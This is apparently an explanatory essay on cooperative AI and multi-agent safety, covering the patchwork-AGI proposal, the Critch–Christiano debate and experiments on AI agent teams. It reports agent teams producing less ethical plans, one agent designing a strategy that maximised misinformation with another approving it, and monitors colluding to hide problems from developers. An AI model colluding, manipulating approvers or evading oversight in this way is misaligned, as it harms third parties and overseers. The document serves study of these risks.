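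Most of these scores come from models playing against themselves. The average was 6 points lower when different models played each other. Like the Melting Pot score, which counted only the focal agents' rewards, the GT-HarmBench score counts only the two players' payoffs. It can therefore detect miscoordination and conflict, but not collusion, which harms third parties.

### General intelligence from many agents

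A group of Google DeepMind researchers has developed the idea of emergent agency much further. Two of them, Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier, had co-written the Foundation's report. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. The usual assumption is that it will first appear as a single system.

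Tomašev and colleagues give the example of agents producing a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse them. Together they can produce a report that none could produce alone. The researchers argue that such a network could become generally capable with enough agents and enough different skills.

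Much of their argument is economic. The most powerful models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will often choose cheaper, specialised ones. Shared communication standards then make it easier for these agents to find one another and delegate work. How soon a patchwork of agents could emerge depends on the cost of connecting them. If that cost stays high, the network will stay sparse.

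Tomašev and colleagues also based their argument partly on the uneven abilities of single models, most of which could not complete software tasks at the time that take a person three hours. This part is already dated, because single models can now complete much longer tasks. As they improve, it becomes more likely that one of them will reach general intelligence before a network does. The argument about cost is less affected, because a cheap specialized model can still be the better choice for routine work.

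A patchwork might also be difficult to recognise, because developers usually test systems one at a time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and looking for clusters that have begun to work together as a stable unit. They propose four layers of protection:

- **Market design.** Agents would deal with one another in a controlled market, each with a digital identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on high-stakes work, an agent would put down a deposit, which it would lose if it acted maliciously or negligently. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or halt activity that threatened to get out of hand.
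- **Safety of each agent.** To enter the market, an agent would have to meet standards for alignment, resistance to attack and the ability to be shut down.
- **Monitoring.** Trained overseers would watch for risks across the whole market and have the authority to intervene.
- **Regulation.** Governments would set rules on liability, insurance and concentrations of power.

The market could also charge agents for harm they do to others. For example, an agent would pay more to add near-duplicates to a shared database, because they make searches slower and less accurate for everyone.

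The main difficulty is that the market is useful only if agents can affect the world outside it, and every channel to the outside can also let harm out. Tomašev and colleagues want people to approve important actions, but concede that a capable network of agents could overwhelm or manipulate those people. Safety checks also take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. One proposed remedy is a safety certificate that lets an agent charge more.

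This is still a plan, and its designers recommend first testing several versions on narrow tasks. It also depends on agents staying inside a designed market, but *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper that the plan builds on, treats an open economy that emerges without design as the default.

### Funding and policy

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced a call for research worth up to $10 million, with support from Google.org. This is about three times the total of the grants the Foundation had listed by December 2024. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives four priorities: realistic test environments, the study of how networks of agents behave, secure systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor and control large groups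 of agents.

Researchers could apply for up to $1 million each by 8 August, and the funders expected to announce the awards in the autumn. The selection criteria favoured problems that commercial incentives were unlikely to lead companies to solve, and for-profit companies could not lead projects.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, draws on work from the period of the workshops. It cites the 2021 *Nature* commentary on the benefits of cooperation between agents, and the 2025 risk report on why making each model safe is not enough. It lists the risk report as one of three papers that inspired it, along with *Distributional AGI Safety* and an ARIA paper on secure agreements between agents. It also credits 13 earlier works, the oldest from 1986, including *Open Problems*. The programme's influence on the call is therefore well documented, but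 it is one of many, and the call does not mention the workshops.

The Foundation has also worked on policy. At a conference in Paris in 2026, it held a workshop for 40 experts with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, according to the Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*. The Foundation's *New Memo*, from September, summarises the resulting recommendations. They include standard IDs for agents, tests of how agents behave with other systems, automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability rules and insurance. Several of these proposals closely resemble DeepMind's, but they apply to agents in general, not only to those in a purpose-built market.

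Governments and international groups have also taken up the subject. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) includes a chapter on governing groups of agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents include "multi-agent stability", and its research priorities include attacking groups of agents to find their weaknesses and monitoring them for coordinated misuse.

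Casper and Mindermann describe safety practices for multi-agent systems as still a matter of research, unlike some of the other principles, which are easier to put into practice. Multi-agent risk is also not among the three research priorities they call critical in light of the past year's events. Those are growing misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and AI systems that resist or undermine human oversight.

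## Does cooperative AI complement single-agent alignment or distract from it?

The founders of cooperative AI left vertical coordination, between a person and the machine that serves them, to alignment research and focused mainly on horizontal coordination, between several principals. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Dafoe and colleagues describe a driver who blocks the cars behind while waiting for a parking space. The driver would let them pass, but not if one of them might take the space. Even if every car drove itself and did exactly what its passengers wanted, the cars could still get stuck, because none could make a promise that the others had reason to believe. Vincent Conitzer makes the same point in his lecture slides, writing that intelligence plus value alignment "still allows game-theoretic tragedies".

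Dafoe and colleagues proposed adding cooperation to existing research goals such as safety, fairness and robustness. But researchers' time is limited, so someone still has to decide how much each field gets. The best-known argument about this took place online in 2020 and 2021, in two posts by Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in the comments on them.

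### Critch's case

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* appeared on 19 November 2020, about three weeks before the first workshop. In it, Critch argues that alignment research usually considers one person and one AI system, while the world will contain many of both. He sees alignment as a useful first step that cannot by itself prevent a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

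Part of his argument is about scale. Suppose AI systems perform some operation a million times, each time with a small, independent chance of disaster. To have even a 55% chance of avoiding disaster, each operation has to be about 99.99994% safe, because 0.9999994 to the millionth power is about 0.55.

Critch scored ten research areas out of 10, and called the scores "entirely subjective". Five of them show the pattern:

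| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability (understanding how models work inside) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning (teaching machines what a person wants) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

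Preference learning scores low because companies have strong commercial reasons to work on it. Accountability scores high because governments can more easily demand something once researchers have shown it is possible. If the methods are still ten years away, a company can plausibly call a proposed rule unworkable.

But multi-agent reinforcement learning, the specialism of many of the workshops' organisers, gets only 2 in the ranking, because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines. He thought the most helpful projects in this area would get separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, since this could prevent destructive conflicts.

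In March 2021 Critch followed this with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells several stories of human extinction in which no single person or machine is the cause. In one, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back lose out to their competitors. The automated companies trade with one another faster than regulators can follow. They also sell goods so cheaply that it is hard to argue against them. Eventually they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

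Critch then changes the details, so that engineers lose their jobs before managers in one version and the banks automate too in another, but the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even if different people lead at different times or someone wanders off and has to catch up.

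If competition drives the process, correcting one AI system at a time may not stop it. Critch therefore wanted people to reduce competitive pressure as well as give each system better goals. He called the two approaches complementary and "arguably necessary". He also praised *Open Problems* for bringing together specialists in multi-agent learning and people who worked on extinction risk, and hoped for more such work.

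### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, agreed that the world would be better if people could reach mutually beneficial deals more often. But he thought Critch's stories would basically not happen if each AI system were well aligned with its owner. He asked why a company would maximise production if its AI managers were trying to benefit its shareholders. If the companies were collectively heading for disaster, he argued, an aligned AI chief executive would explain this to the board.

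Christiano accepted that competition forces companies to invest, but not that it determines what people do with the proceeds. He also thought that looking after people would cost little. He estimated that if owners on average save 99% of their income and one saves only 95%, that owner's share of the economy will fall by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, the loss is nearer a third, which slightly strengthens his point.

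Critch replied that the boards themselves would give up control. To keep up with rivals, a board tells its AI chief executive to check in less often. The AI warns that its decisions will drift away from what the board wants, and the board tells it to carry on. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but they fail to agree to do so.

Christiano sees a central example of misalignment in an AI that keeps its owner satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and blames the drift on the boards' failure to bargain. They therefore disagree partly about what to call the same failure. They also had very different expectations about what would prevent it. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that competition between cultures would lead to extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover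 by a single power.

Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion, thought reasonably effective alignment would remove most of the risk. He argued that a few governments hold most of the relevant power, so their leaders would be few enough to make a deal, and honest AI advisers would warn them if they were about to get themselves killed. Another commenter imagined well-meaning advisers that bargain badly and persuade their governments to make hair-trigger threats. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems that incompetent. The commenter was less sure, because leaders might assume a system that excels at other things must also be good at bargaining.

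Christiano thought that coordination problems between reasonably aligned AI systems would be much like those between people, so helping existing people and institutions coordinate would generally be more valuable than multi-agent reinforcement learning. Critch agreed that such help was valuable, but thought Christiano underestimated what technical research could contribute to it.

Critch also denied that he wanted Christiano to stop working on alignment. "Failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem", he wrote, and solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. He was advising new researchers to work on multi-agent questions, because he expected technology companies to work on alignment anyway. Christiano pointed out that in Critch's story, companies try and fail to make their AI systems do what the companies want.

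Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought the stories needed failures of both alignment and coordination, so fixing either would make them much less plausible. He guessed that more technical research on alignment would do more good, and he objected to Critch's low scores for it because he thought they were wrong and expected many people to read them. He put the risk of an existential failure of alignment at 10% without work by people concerned about the long-term future. He was also more optimistic than Critch that existing institutions would handle the governance problems.

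Shah nevertheless came to think that it wasn't very important to settle which field was more valuable, because a researcher's own interest in the subject would usually matter more. This makes it harder to call cooperative AI a distraction, since many of the people it attracts might have contributed less if they had worked on alignment instead.

### Could aligned AI do the work for us?

Vanessa Kosoy made a different objection in the same discussion, arguing that people whose AI systems were aligned with them could ask those systems to design cooperative ones. Even uncooperative systems would have a reason to redesign themselves to cooperate if they saw some chance that others would do the same. Cooperation might then reduce to "just" solving alignment, though Kosoy thought the question needed more research.

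This argument has some force as advice on priorities. If an AI assistant will be able to solve a problem quickly in a few years, researchers have less reason to work on it now. But the argument assumes that the assistant will be built and finish its research before anyone makes an irreversible decision.

People could make dangerous commitments on behalf of their AI systems before those systems are able to advise against them. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly locks the steering wheel first can force the other to give way, so both have a reason to hurry. If both lock their wheels, they crash. Making such a commitment also takes much less time than researching how to avoid one.

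In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni describe how aligned AI systems could end up in a conflict that none of their principals would endorse on reflection. They say that a system must either lack some ability that cooperation requires or misunderstand what its overseers want from a bargain, and that consulting the overseers must also fail to prevent the mistake. Consultation could fail if the developers have already locked in a design that can't make credible promises, or if the AI has unintentionally distorted the overseers' preferences.

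The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the last part of a series, partly accepts the argument for delegating questions to aligned AI assistants. It recommends putting off questions that these assistants could answer later, and working now on how to use them well and how to avoid bad early commitments.

Clifton and colleagues also see a use for this work if alignment fails. Suppose overseers train two AI systems together and keep whichever earns more reward. Each system then gains by reducing the other's reward, and may learn to be spiteful. The overseers can remove this incentive by not making the systems compete, even if they don't know what goals the systems are learning. Oesterheld similarly proposes contests that don't create incentives for spite. Forethought's *Project Ideas* also notes a significant overlap between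 cooperative AI and backup plans for misaligned AI.

*Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative*, published by Google DeepMind in June 2026, is a more recent challenge to the delegation argument. It concerns systems that learn to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback. Deploying such a system changes how everyone else behaves, so its training no longer matches the conditions it faces. If this is right, a system could be extremely good at solving tasks and still be a poor choice for designing cooperative AI. Kosoy's argument would then hold only if the aligned systems were also good at reasoning about how others will respond to them.

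### Two ideas of fairness

Agents can fail to agree even when both want to cooperate. In this invented example, two companies send AI agents to choose a plan for a joint project:

| Outcome | Company A | Company B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Plan 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Company A's agent insists on Plan 1 because it takes fairness to mean the highest total, while Company B's agent insists on Plan 2 because it takes fairness to mean equal shares. Both companies would gain from either plan, but they get nothing if neither agent gives way.

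*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, a 2021 workshop paper by Stastny, Riché and colleagues including Dafoe and Clifton, studies this problem. They point out that researchers had usually tested cooperation in games with a single cooperative outcome that everyone could accept. In games with several cooperative outcomes, learning methods designed to produce cooperation could fail because the agents learned different norms. Agents that could switch between norms cooperated significantly more.

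A flexible agent can be exploited, however. If Company B's agent accepts Plan 1 whenever its counterpart insists, Company A can get 8 every time by insisting, whether or not it believes the plan is fair. But if Company B's agent never gives way, it will sometimes lose a deal worth having. Stastny and colleagues found no way to avoid this trade-off entirely.

Better alignment might not help, because each agent may already represent its company's view of fairness accurately. But people have the same difficulty, as one would expect from Christiano's argument. In this example, the agents could also ask their companies, which would probably prefer some deal to none. The problem is more serious when there is no time to ask or when the companies refuse to compromise.

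### Aligned agents in a group

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behaviour by one AI agent carries over to a group. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly tested.

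Ten tasks asked for a business plan from an imaginary consultancy. Each was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company, and the plan had to achieve a similar business goal, such as raising a regional bank's profits. In the teams, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another to produce the plan. The single agent received a list of the same roles, with instructions to simulate their discussion. A language model graded the plans for business value and for ethics, using Anthropic's published principles for Claude as the ethical standard.

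The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend news articles, and false stories tended to attract more views. The second had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. On the consultancy tasks, their ethics scores were 2.92 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and refusals scored well on ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters who judged 74 of the plans also found the teams' plans less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

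The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents with a narrow job, such as making financial projections, tended not to consider the ethics of the whole plan. Agents with broader roles sometimes raised concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped including them. Review by another agent didn't reliably help either. In one run of the news task, an agent designed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved it despite having written a more balanced program.

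The results were different with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model. These are the differences in ethics scores between single agents and teams, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment training for single agents can close the gap but doesn't do so reliably. The two models may differ in ways other than alignment, so the experiment can't show exactly what closed it. Not every model had a gap to close. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini's teams had trouble following even basic instructions, such as the format for emails.

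The experiment is good evidence that developers should test groups as well as single agents. It is weaker evidence for Critch's position, because all the agents in a team worked for the same client towards the same goal and had nothing to bargain over. In the founders' terms, this was mostly a vertical failure, in which a group did not follow its developer's principles. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when well-aligned systems compete. The improvement with Opus 4.5 also gives some support to putting alignment first.

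### Cooperation that harms others

Research on cooperation could also do harm, which is a more serious objection than distraction. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged this in 2020, noting that agents can use cooperative skills to exclude others and that some of these skills are closely related to coercion. For example, an agent that understands what others want can use that knowledge to threaten them. The Melting Pot agents cooperated well with one another when they teamed up against outsiders.

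Critch had a similar worry about the part of multi-agent learning he considered most promising. Machines that learn to cooperate with one another could also learn to collude against people. If they cooperated better and faster than people do, they could gradually push people out of decisions altogether. Collusion could also undermine single-agent alignment, because a developer who uses one AI system to monitor another relies on the monitor to report problems, and a colluding monitor could help hide them.

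The Cooperative AI Foundation's answer is differential progress, which means favouring advances that help cooperation more than they help its misuse. This is hard to apply to a general skill such as negotiation, because two companies may need the same skill to plan a joint project as to fix prices, which harms their customers.

Some measures are easier to judge than others. Training that doesn't reward spite makes conflict less likely without giving an agent a new way to coerce anyone. Records of agreements that regulators can inspect hinder cartels more than honest partners. Binding commitments are harder to judge, because agents can use them to make threats as well as promises. Tests would also need to measure the effects on outsiders, which neither the Melting Pot score nor GT-HarmBench did.

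Critch thought some safety research on single systems also had a mixed effect. In his view, companies release a system once it is reliable enough to use, so research that makes systems more robust mainly brings the release forward. Christiano replied that this didn't fit Critch's own story, in which companies adopt less aligned systems because they are more capable. The two left the question of timing open, partly because much of the relevant information about companies' plans was confidential. If Critch is right, funders should also ask whether research on single systems improves safety more than it speeds up deployment.
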